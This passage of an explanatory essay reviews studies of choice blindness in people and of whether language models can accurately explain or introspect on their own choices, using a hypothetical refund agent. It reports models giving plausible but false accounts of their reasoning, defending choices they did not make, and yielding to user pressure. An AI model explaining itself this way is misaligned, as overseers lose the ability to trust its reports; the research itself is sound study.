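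The researchers also planted a hidden cause in the same system. For ten time steps, they fed the planner demand readings that were 600 megawatts too high. The planner's estimates drifted upward, and it acted on them. Three models wrote 30 explanations during this period and never questioned the readings. GPT-4o described one increase in generation as a routine response to rising demand, which was plausible but wrong, because the false readings had caused the increase. It is doubtful that the models could have noticed, since the readings were only about 1% too high, not much more than the planner's normal error, and each explanation drew on a single time step. The researchers didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught the problem. As with the stockings, a failure to name the cause means less if the cause was very hard to detect.

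Both results show what models write when they have no access to the cause. They don't measure how well an agent explains its own actions, but a test of self-explanation needs this baseline. Researchers could ask an agent to explain its own mistakes, give the same logs to a second model, and compare how often each names the real cause. If the agent does no better than the second model, its explanations are no evidence that it has special knowledge of why it failed.

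### Outputs like any other

Sarkar argues that users have no more reason to believe an agent's explanation of its answer than to believe the answer itself, because explanations are "outputs like any other". He calls them "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are supposed to explain. They may be right or wrong, and they may appeal to causes and logic, but they "cannot look any further beneath the object than the object itself can". He considers even "rationalisation" too generous a word, since it implies some reflection on what one has done.

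The experiments support the practical side of this position. In most of the hint experiments, models gave an ordinary reason instead of the demonstrated cause, and Claude 3.5 Haiku described an addition method it had not used. Even a detailed explanation therefore needs to be checked against other evidence. DeepSeek V4's self-criticism suggests that candour doesn't make an explanation much more reliable.

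The evidence doesn't establish Sarkar's stronger claim that models cannot explain themselves. If models omit a cause most of the time in an experiment, this shows that their explanations are unreliable under those conditions, but not that they lacked access to the information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 did mention the hint in a substantial minority of cases, though the experiments don't establish whether they detected its influence or inferred it from the prompt. An explanation can also be true even though it is an output like any other. A model's statement that Paris is the capital of France is reliable because training has tied that output to the facts. Experiments on privileged access can test whether anything ties an agent's explanation to the cause of its action.

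Sarkar thinks exoplanations can be useful as long as nobody mistakes them for a report of the mechanism. He suggests that a system should say it can't explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against its answer, which may help the user think critically about it. The refund agent's manager could likewise treat the agent's account as a list of possible causes to test. The human experiments suggest that she should add causes of her own, especially the dull ones that a plausible explanation is most likely to leave out, such as the order of the complaints in the queue or a forgotten line in the agent's notes.

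## Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that the word pair "ocean-moon" made students more likely to name Tide, but not that any particular student had given the wrong reason. Researchers at Lund University found a way to show this for individuals. They let a person choose between two things, secretly handed over the rejected one, and asked why the person had chosen it. If the answer cites a feature that only the rejected option has, that feature can't be the reason for the original choice. The researchers used the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice the swap.

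These experiments test a more basic kind of self-knowledge than the stocking study did. The shoppers knew which stockings they had picked but were wrong about why, whereas people who defend a swapped option are wrong about what they picked. The refund agent could make the same mistake when its manager asks why it refunded an order, and explain a refund it didn't make.

### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a conjuror's trick. The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. He had hidden a copy of the other photograph behind each one. When the participant pointed to a face, he laid the pictures down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the visible one with his sleeve. About two seconds later, the participant picked up the photograph they had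 rejected and explained the choice.

Each of 120 people saw 15 pairs and gave reasons for six of their choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped. Some had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some took as long as they liked. The researchers excluded two people who noticed the trick because it was done clumsily, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at once.

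The researchers then asked everyone whether anything had seemed odd, eventually described the trick, and let anyone who now reported a suspicion look through the pictures for swapped ones. In total, participants detected only 26% of the swaps, even including those picked out by people who also mistook genuine choices for swaps. Unlimited time helped somewhat, but the similarity of the faces made no overall difference. Among participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap if someone had tried it on them.

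Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped compared the reasons people gave for swapped and real choices. They found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. After a swap, people were no more likely to laugh, have nothing to say or use the past tense, and their answers were about as long. They questioned their own motives more often, but in only 5% of those answers.

Some answers fitted only the substituted photo, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had chosen a blonde. Others fitted only the original, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the substituted photo looked solemn. Many were too general to assign to either. A participant who says "she has a nice face" may be describing what attracted them to the original, so not every answer after an unnoticed swap is a confabulation.

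Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also make up reasons for choices they did make, since the two sets of answers look so alike. The similarity alone doesn't prove this, because a true reason and an invented one can sound the same. It does show that a listener can't tell them apart by confidence or detail, and the refund agent's manager has the same problem.

### Jam, tea and moral convictions

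Strangers' faces are hard to remember, and people have little at stake in which one they prefer, so *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) tested choices between products in a supermarket. The researchers set up a tasting stand in Lund and asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams by taste and two teas by smell. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider inside, with one product in each half. While a colleague talked to the shopper, an experimenter turned the jars over, so that when shoppers tasted their "chosen" jam again, they were tasting the other one.

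The researchers counted a swap as noticed if the shopper objected, claimed afterwards to have noticed, or remarked that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. Even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half of the swaps. Half of the shoppers knew they would take their chosen product home. This made no difference to how many jam swaps they noticed, and they noticed fewer of the tea swaps than the other shoppers did (20% compared with 46%).

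Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, studied opinions that people might be expected to know they hold. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general moral principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime. A slip of paper carrying some of the statements then came off onto the back of the clipboard, exposing versions with the opposite meaning. The ratings did not change, so a person who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to favour it strongly. The experimenter asked the person to read the statement aloud, summed up the apparent view ("so you do agree that...?"), and asked for an explanation.

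| What people had chosen or rated | Swaps noticed at once | Noticed at once or later |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 13% | 26% |
| Jam | 14% | 33% |
| Tea | 14% | 32% |
| Moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| Current moral issues | 49% | 50% |

69% of the participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected. They were more likely to object when their original rating was stronger, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at either end of the scale. Participants who did object usually thought they had misread the question, and almost none suspected the clipboard.

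How often people miss a swap depends on the material, so the table doesn't give a general rate. People notice swaps more often when the items are familiar. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which children choosing between chocolate brands they knew caught about 85% of swaps.

### After someone has defended the swap

If people come to prefer what they have defended, a false account can influence what they do next. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested this by having participants choose between faces again after a swap. The participants' new preferences carried over into later choices, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which applies the method to people who rate AI answers and to language models. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness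 Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) also describes earlier findings of an increased preference for the swapped-in option, though only seconds after the choice.

Political studies disagree about how far the effect extends. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's survey answers during a Swedish general election so that the respondents seemed to belong to the opposing camp. Participants noticed at most 22% of the altered answers, and Wu reports that the reversals shifted their voting intentions. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no such shift in Argentina. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily".

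People can miss a swap even when they still remember their original choice. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, then showed them some ratings that had been changed by three points. Participants missed about 41% of these changes. When the researchers told them soon afterwards that some ratings had been false and asked for the originals, participants gave the false rating in only 3% of trials. They still had the information but had not used it to check the ratings they were shown. An agent could likewise have the correct record in its context and fail to use it.

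### Did they really fail to notice?

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, thought the usual question, "Why did you choose this picture?", was to blame, because it invites a justification and comes when the wrong picture is already in the person's hand. They repeated the card trick with 30 students, but for one swapped choice per student, the picture stayed face down and the student turned it over only after a long interview in which the interviewer never asked why. She had the student imagine being back at the moment the two faces appeared, then asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next, and how the student had known that the decision was made.

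Students noticed 20 of 25 swaps after an interview and 16 of 48 without one. Those figures include swaps they identified only at the end of the experiment, but immediate detections also rose, from five of 48 to eight of 25. The interviewer knew which pictures were false, which Petitmengin and colleagues defend by saying that she never suggested anything about the faces. A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group who spent half an hour recalling the faces in an ordinary way. Rehearsing a face for that long would probably help anyone notice a swap.

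The result shows that people can recall what they chose if someone helps them before the false evidence appears. Petitmengin and colleagues also conclude that their method gives access to the process of deciding. The swap test can't confirm this, because a student who remembers the right face may still be wrong about what made it attractive.

Some participants may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Grassi and colleagues call this covert detection. They moved the task to a computer, which showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs and swapped eight of their choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps as they happened. After learning about the trick, they picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass, with few false alarms. All of them said they had noticed false pictures. Nine of the ten who had never objected had taken the mismatches to be part of the experiment, and eight of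 the ten said they had given reasons for the false pictures anyway. Others had thought they must have pressed the wrong key.

The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils were wider after swaps, even unmentioned ones, than after real choices. The widening could reflect a conflict that never reached awareness, but given the participants' own statements, covert detection (noticing a swap without saying so) is the simpler explanation for the colour photographs.

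It explains less when the pictures are faces. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white pictures of women's faces and could later pick out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. They may still have noticed some of the others at the time, because they could later pick out only 53% of the swaps they had openly objected to. The 26% in the original card trick relied on a similar search through the pictures, so it is probably too low, though nobody can say by how much.

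Politeness could also keep people quiet, since objecting comes close to accusing the experimenter of something. Hall and colleagues tried to rule out such demand effects in the moral survey by making it easy to object. They set no time limit and promised not to judge anyone's views. They also point out that everyone has ticked the wrong box on a form at some time, which should make an objection easier, and argue that people who had secretly noticed the swap would have been less surprised to learn about it. According to Grassi and colleagues, studies of whether more compliant people let more swaps pass have had mixed results.

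Choice blindness is therefore less common than the early detection rates suggest, because some participants noticed the swap but were reluctant to say so. This doesn't help someone who relies on the explanation, since participants who noticed and went along with the swap gave the same false reasons as those who hadn't noticed.

### Fifty people who rate AI answers

Companies train language models partly on human preferences. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their picks, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Wu recruited 50 people online for what looked like an ordinary annotation job. Each compared 20 pairs of answers and explained about half of their choices. For four of those explanations, the page showed the rejected answer under a heading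 that labeled it as the participant's choice.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant, choosing between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, picked the one that explained the link with Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate" and cited a detail found only in that answer.

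That participant was not typical. Wu had language models compare each explanation with both answers, then checked the classifications by hand. Only 42 explanations drew on the swapped-in answer, while 69 drew on the original and 71 were too vague to trace to either. Someone who typed reasons from memory without rereading the page would have written an explanation that fitted the original and had no chance to notice the swap. The 91% figure therefore measures how often participants did not object, and clear defences of the swapped-in answer made up only 21%.

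The preferences may also have been weak. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Wu argues that weak preferences corrupt training without anyone noticing, and tested how corrupted labels affect reward models by flipping some at random. Flipping between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model, halved the margin by which the model separated better answers from worse ones. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check would probably miss. The swaps came after participants had clicked, so they would not have corrupted the labels. They are evidence about labels only if people who miss a swap also had little reason for their original choice.

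### Fifteen models told that they chose the other answer

Wu then gave a similar task to fifteen language models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model read two answers, chose the better one and gave its reasons. In the next message, the user congratulated the model as if it had chosen the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. The model's first reply was still in its context.

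Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement about which answer they had preferred in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33% of trials, and were more likely to do so when their preference was probably weak. In an early test, DeepSeek-V3 called one answer unhelpful and repetitive. When it was then told that it had preferred that answer, it praised the same text as clear and relevant and criticized the one it had actually chosen.

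Most of these models did far better than the human annotators, but the models could read their earlier choice and reasons, while the annotators had to rely on memory. To test how much this mattered, Wu had the models answer the first question with only a letter. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, one became less likely, and six still rejected it almost every time.

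The letter was still in the context, so DeepSeek-R1 could have caught the error by reading it. A paragraph of reasons contradicts the user more obviously than a letter does, and this model apparently needed that to notice the error. Wu suggests that the six robust models reevaluated the two answers, but they could equally have read the letter. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

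In another condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. A coding error had spoiled this condition for the other two. A model that gives in here abandons its choice without being wrong about what it chose. This weakness is separate from accepting a false account of the choice, since most of the models that corrected a calmly stated falsehood gave in when the user expressed an opinion. An engineer who tells an agent what it did and what she thinks of it could trigger both weaknesses.

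Models can also rate an option more highly because they picked it. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, and Wu cites a study by Zhuang and colleagues that reports it in language-model agents used as evaluators. If the bias applies to whichever option the context presents as chosen, an agent that accepts a false record of its choice will overrate the recorded option, much as people came to prefer the faces they had been tricked into defending.

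Stronger models have replaced most of the fifteen models, so the acceptance rates are out of date. How the successful models caught the error will probably matter for longer.

### Rereading and remembering

A model can object to a false statement about its choice by comparing the user's message with its own earlier reply. The user, or any other model with the transcript, could make the same comparison, so success on this task is no evidence that the model has privileged access to its own choice. Success also depends entirely on the text. If the earlier reply is deleted, the evidence is gone, and if it is rewritten, even a careful reader will confidently reach the wrong conclusion.

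Remembering a choice would require information from the act of choosing that isn't in the text. For a person, this is a memory of the chosen face. For a model, it could be the activations computed before the reply. Transcripts alone can't show whether a model uses these activations, so an experimenter has to change them while keeping the text the same.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how several of Anthropic's Claude models responded when asked about a word they had not chosen. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then wrote the model's reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". Developers call this prefilling. When he next asked whether the model had meant to say "bread" or had said it by accident, the model typically disowned the word.

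In other trials, Lindsey injected a pattern of activations associated with bread into the model's processing of the original sentence, before the planted reply. The text was identical, but the model tended to say it had meant the word. It made up a story about why bread had come to mind, and in one published example it backed away from the story as too strange.

Several controls support the interpretation that the model was consulting its earlier state. Injecting the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting the matching pattern after the planted reply. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though many of the other models showed it to some degree. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection had not simply overwritten what it read. But the injection might have changed what the sentence suggested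 to the model, and the model could then have inferred that "bread" was a natural reply without consulting any earlier intention. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between these two explanations.

On either reading, the model's claim to have meant a word depended on something not visible in the transcript. This is better evidence of privileged access than anything in the fifteen-model test, and it fits Lindsey's finding that the same models can sometimes detect and name an injected concept. But the access is limited. The model was judging whether a word fitted its earlier state, and it accepted the word even when that state had been faked. The reasons it then gave for choosing the word could not have been true, because the experimenter had chosen it.

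### Replacing every "the"

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tampered with models' replies as they wrote them. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. Nineteen open-weight models, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, answered 100 simple factual questions with 101 different substitutes. Nobody asked them whether anything was wrong. Three of the nineteen also judged, by majority vote, whether a model had remarked on the stray word in each reply.

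The share of replies that did so ranged from 1% to 46%, depending on the model. At most 1.3% of any model's replies stated that a word had been substituted, and the rate across all models was below 0.1%. Replies that mentioned the odd word usually gave an innocent explanation for it. One model, asked how many days are in a week, apologised for the "Rowboat" in its answer and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Another told the user that "doormat" must be a typo in the question. A third said it had been trying to be playful with "scarf."

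These models had no reason to suspect interference, and neither did the people in the park who decided they had misread a question. The method also made the true explanation hard to write, because the software kept replacing "the" in any sentence about the problem. Between 62 and 97 per cent of the replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the replacement word. The models were also fairly small, and Cetoli compressed several of them to fit on one graphics card, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

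Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is higher when a model has given a low probability to the words that come next. It rose after the substitutions in all nineteen models, including those that almost never mentioned them. This rise only partly parallels the widened pupils of people who said nothing. A stray "scarf" makes the next words harder to predict no matter who wrote the sentence, so the rise doesn't show that a model recognised that it had not intended the word. The people with wide pupils could also often say later which pictures were false, and the benchmark has no equivalent question.

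Asking models directly whether their reasoning was changed seems to help only a little. Cetoli cites experiments by Cywiński and colleagues and by Napa and colleagues, who edited models' reasoning traces and then asked about tampering. Both groups reported modest detection rates. A plain yes-or-no question is also a poor test, because models lean towards yes.

### Agents with an altered history

These results predict that agents will be less choice blind than people while their history is intact, and possibly more choice blind than people once it has changed. Suppose the refund agent refunded a broken lamp but refused to refund a coat that was returned late. If the manager asks why it refunded the coat, a good model with the full session in its context should correct her.

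Now suppose the session has grown long and the harness has replaced its early part with a summary that mixes up the two orders. The agent reads that it refunded the coat. In the bare-letter test, DeepSeek-R1 could still find the true choice, but here nothing contradicts the manager, so even the models that did well in that test should accept the false claim and explain the refund. The explanation will probably cite the customer's distress or a generous reading of the rules. It would be a reasonable inference from a bad record, but the agent would present it in the first person as its own decision. It would be more accurate to reply that the summary mentions a refund for the coat and that the agent no longer has the messages in which it made that decision. Quoting the original refusal in the summary should prevent much of this, because the agent could then reread it.

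An agent that takes over a session from another model is in a similar position to the Claude models that had a word inserted into their responses. They disowned "bread" because they would not have said it. The second model is likely to question an inherited action that looks out of character, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist, and to claim one that it might plausibly have taken. Most real mistakes are plausible, so it will probably defend most of them. The reverse error should also occur. Because models pick their words partly at random, an agent sometimes does something it would rarely do, and it may later deny taking a step that is clearly logged as its own.

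An agent is most likely to notice that someone has edited the history when the edit contradicts the surrounding text. A changed order number, for example, will stand out if the customer's messages still mention the lamp. Even then, the substitution benchmark suggests that the agent will report its own slip or a user's mistake before it suspects tampering. An operator investigating a possible intrusion should therefore not treat an agent's admission of a typo as evidence that nobody touched the record.

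The manager can reduce the risk by how she words her question. Asking "Why did you refund the coat?" gives the agent an account of what it did, as the false heading gave the annotators one. If she instead asks "Which orders did you refund, and where does the history show it?", the agent has to look at the history before it explains, and she can check its answer against the log.

She can also test whether her agent remembers its decisions or just rereads the transcript. She can copy finished sessions, reverse one decision in half of the copies, and ask her agent and a second model the same neutral question about each. If both object to the same edits, her agent is probably just rereading, and it would miss an edit that leaves the text consistent.

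## When reports of one's own reasons are accurate

Nisbett and Wilson, like the Lund researchers, designed their experiments to catch people in error, so we can't use the results to estimate how often ordinary accounts are true. That matters to the refund agent's manager because, if some kinds of explanation are usually right, she can act on those and use reruns to check the rest.

### What reaches short-term memory

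*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) answered Nisbett and Wilson with a model of how people report their thinking. At any moment, a person attends to a few items, perhaps four, and holds them in short-term memory (now often called working memory). People can put these items into words directly. Some items pass into long-term memory, and people can retrieve those later, with gaps and mistakes. If information never reached short-term memory, people can't retrieve it and have to infer an answer when asked about it.

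Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head produces a carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and the final 765, and could report each of them. When adding 3 and 4, they can report only the 7, because adults recall that sum from memory without any steps they could notice. As a skill becomes automatic with practice, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert may be unable to describe steps that a beginner could.

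On this account, the shoppers in the stocking study had probably never thought about position, so they had to guess when asked about it. This doesn't mean that people are also wrong about the things they did think about.

This account risks being circular, because one could explain away any wrong report by saying that the person hadn't attended to the cause. Ericsson and Simon acknowledge that they need the model to interpret the same data that test it. The best evidence for the model is that better questioning recovers reports that casual questioning missed. In several experiments, people who had learned to pair A with B and B with C then learned to pair A with C faster, but casual questioning afterwards found no sign that they had used B as a link. Dean and Martin instead showed people each item again as soon as they had learned the last list, and asked exactly what came to mind. Most people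 reported at least one linking word, and the faster learning seemed to come from those links. After ten extra rounds of practice, people reported fewer links, as the model predicts for a skill that is becoming automatic.

Thinking aloud differs from explaining. A person who thinks aloud keeps working on the task and says whatever passes through their mind. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) suggests multiplying 24 by 36 as a warm-up, which produces fragments such as "carry the 2" and "one forty four". A person who explains has to select, order and complete their thoughts for a listener, which brings in ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had. The paper cites more than 30 further studies that support this distinction. Thinking aloud did not change the sequence of people's thoughts, but explaining often changed how well they did the task, usually improving it.

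An agent's reasoning trace looks like thinking aloud, because the model writes it while working and each line can influence the next. Its later reply to the manager is an explanation. This difference is a limited reason to prefer the trace. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's rule that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains", so a factor missing from the trace may still have influenced the agent. In the experiments with planted hints, even what the traces contained was unreliable, because the hint had shaped the reasons they gave.

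### A hundred choices between two homes

In a series of experiments reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested people on the kind of information they should be able to report under this model. Participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or, in another study, two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then rated how much each attribute had counted, and the researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. If someone keeps picking the larger home even when its kitchen is worse, for example, size must matter more to them than the kitchen.

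For each person, the researchers then correlated the nine reported weights with the nine estimated ones. The average correlation was .80 for homes, .86 in a second study that generated new pairs of homes for every participant, and .57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which makes a perfect correlation easy to achieve. Excluding participants who relied on a single attribute, the averages were still .75, .82 and .52.

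People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. A minority weighed every attribute and added up the results, while most took shortcuts, such as going by one attribute or noting only which home was better on each. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the whole combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's own standard by showing each choice-maker's 100 decisions to an observer and paying the observer to work out the weights. Observers' correlations averaged about .63 for homes and .32 for films, well below those of the choice-makers. This was a harder test than the one in the applicant study, where observers had only a general description. The choice-makers may still have drawn on other private knowledge, such as memories of earlier house hunts, but people with more renting experience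 were no more accurate.

The results surprised decision scientists. The 147 who were asked to predict the correlation for homes gave an average of .44, and senior faculty gave .32. Only three of them predicted a correlation as high as .80.

The study's design favoured accuracy because the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the table named every attribute they would later be asked about. The researchers added no influence on the choices beyond what was in the table. The findings are therefore compatible with the stocking study, since a shopper can know that she cares about texture without knowing that she favours the right-hand end of a row. Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained the differences. People who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others.

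### Accuracy, grounding and the thermometer

A model's report about itself can be accurate by luck or from general knowledge. A model that describes itself as a transformer is right, but it may be repeating a fact from its training without inspecting anything. So besides accuracy, Lindsey requires grounding, which means that the description would have been different if the internal state had been. Other researchers add Nisbett and Wilson's requirement that the model be more accurate than an observer with the same outside information.

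A model's report can be accurate and grounded in its internal state without the model having any advantage over an outside observer. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan proposed that an accurate report counts as introspection if the internal state caused it. Song, Lederman and colleagues reply with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). Someone takes a sleeping man's temperature, and when he wakes he reads the thermometer and correctly says that he has a fever. The fever caused his answer, but anyone else in the room could have given it. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

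In their experiment, temperature meant the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging the temperature behind their own sentences than behind other models' sentences, and did no better than chance on either.

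Temperature makes this a weak test of introspection in general. The setting acts on word probabilities after the model has computed them, so the model may have nothing internal to detect. The experiment does show how a self-report can look introspective when the model is basing it only on its own text.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict their own behaviour better than observers could, in a setting where such an advantage was more likely. They asked models to predict properties of their answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character or whether the answer would favour making money. They trained one model on many true facts about its own answers and a second model on the same number of facts about the first model's answers. On new tasks, Llama 3 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points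 more accurately than GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted it. If the predictions had come only from the training facts, both models should have done equally well.

The models needed the training, since before it they did little better than always guessing the most common answer. With training, GPT-4o's accuracy on tasks it had not practised rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The models also failed when the answer was long, such as a story. *Looking Inward* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them, which is close to what an engineer investigating a failure would want to know.

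Both limits make sense if the models work by simulation, computing the answer internally and then identifying the property in question. A model can do this for one word but probably not for a page. Simulation would let a model predict what it will do without being able to explain why, much as a person can predict that they will order the fish without knowing why they prefer it.

A model might also predict itself well because nothing else resembles it so closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by comparing 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training. They measured how probable each model found various sentences, and separately asked it which sentences were grammatical. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than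 they matched those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no such effect, and similarity alone predicted how well one model's answers matched another's probabilities. Every model answered the grammar questions better than chance, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the result. However, none of these models had been trained to report on itself, so the finding doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models had.

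### Macbeth buys a flat

A model's reasons are harder to test than its behavior, but Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) measured them as numerical weights in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters with random preferences. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat, and a random number between −100 and 100 set how much he cared about each of five attributes, including ceiling height and floor area. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices without stating the numbers. They then had the models make new choices, used those choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute.

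The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, which were in other conversations. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and those they actually used.

| Weights the models reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, guessed by the original models | .10 | −.01 |
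| New weights, after learning them from choices | .54 | .50 |
| New weights, after practice in reporting | .74 | .75 |
| Existing weights, before practice | .46 | .40 |
| Existing weights, after practice | .71 | .70 |

The models practiced on examples of correct reports about other characters. This also improved their reports about characters on whom they had received no training at all, so they had learned more than a list of answers. Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with the people in Morris and colleagues' experiments, but the comparison is loose because the models' figure pools hundreds of attributes, while the people's figure averages correlations for individuals.

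These reports were more accurate than the original model's, but the original model had never seen the characters' choices. An observer who had studied the same 50 choices might do as well, so the experiment doesn't establish privileged access. Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether the models were introspecting. Training on the choices might have taught the models to describe the preferences behind them without linking those descriptions to the process of choosing.

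In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) searched for that link in Qwen3-32B, an open model. Early in training, the model already chose much as the characters would (a correlation of .82), but its reports barely matched its choices (.25). Later, the two figures were .92 and .83, although nobody had trained the model to report. The researchers then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately on itself. They measured which of the newly trained parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. These parts overlapped much more in the accurate models (an average similarity of .34, compared with .08 in the others). An accurate report therefore seems to draw on the same stored preference as the choice.

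This is good evidence of grounding in one narrow setting. It also means a model can act on a preference well before it can describe it. Smaller Qwen models that went through the same training learned to choose almost as well but never became accurate at describing their preferences. An agent that has picked up a habit of giving lenient refunds may also be unable to describe it, so its sincere denial would give the manager little evidence that the habit is absent.

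### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey tested grounding by changing a model's internal state. For instance, he recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on an ordinary prompt to get a pattern for capitalized text. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial with the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

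The model had not yet mentioned loudness when it said it had noticed something, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own reply. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength, and other models did so less often. Lindsey warns that even in a correct reply, details such as the model's description of the thought as "overly intense" may be embellishments. He could verify only that the model had detected an injection and named the right concept.

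*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether such a model detects the injection itself. If every trial is either normal or altered, a model can score well by reporting that something is unusual. The researchers therefore added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models often called these trials injections too, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The researchers couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's models because no one outside Anthropic has the necessary access.

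Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to read their own activations. In one, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier, or probe, using only the numbers that represented the input words before the model had processed them. The probe did at least as well as the model. In another experiment, the prompt gave false evidence, for example that the capital of France was Rome, and the model had to predict how strongly it held each of the competing beliefs. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the true belief and 54% about the false one. A probe given only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% and 55% of the time. The models could have succeeded in both experiments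 by understanding the sentences, as Nisbett and Bellows's observers did.

The objection about injections is harder to apply to an experiment in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text and asked the model where it was. A general sense that something is unusual wouldn't identify the place. Three open models averaged 44 to 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers wrote the concept's name into the text and injected nothing, the models rarely picked out its position. However, the experiment used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, and the Llama model reported an injection in more than a third of the trials that had none.

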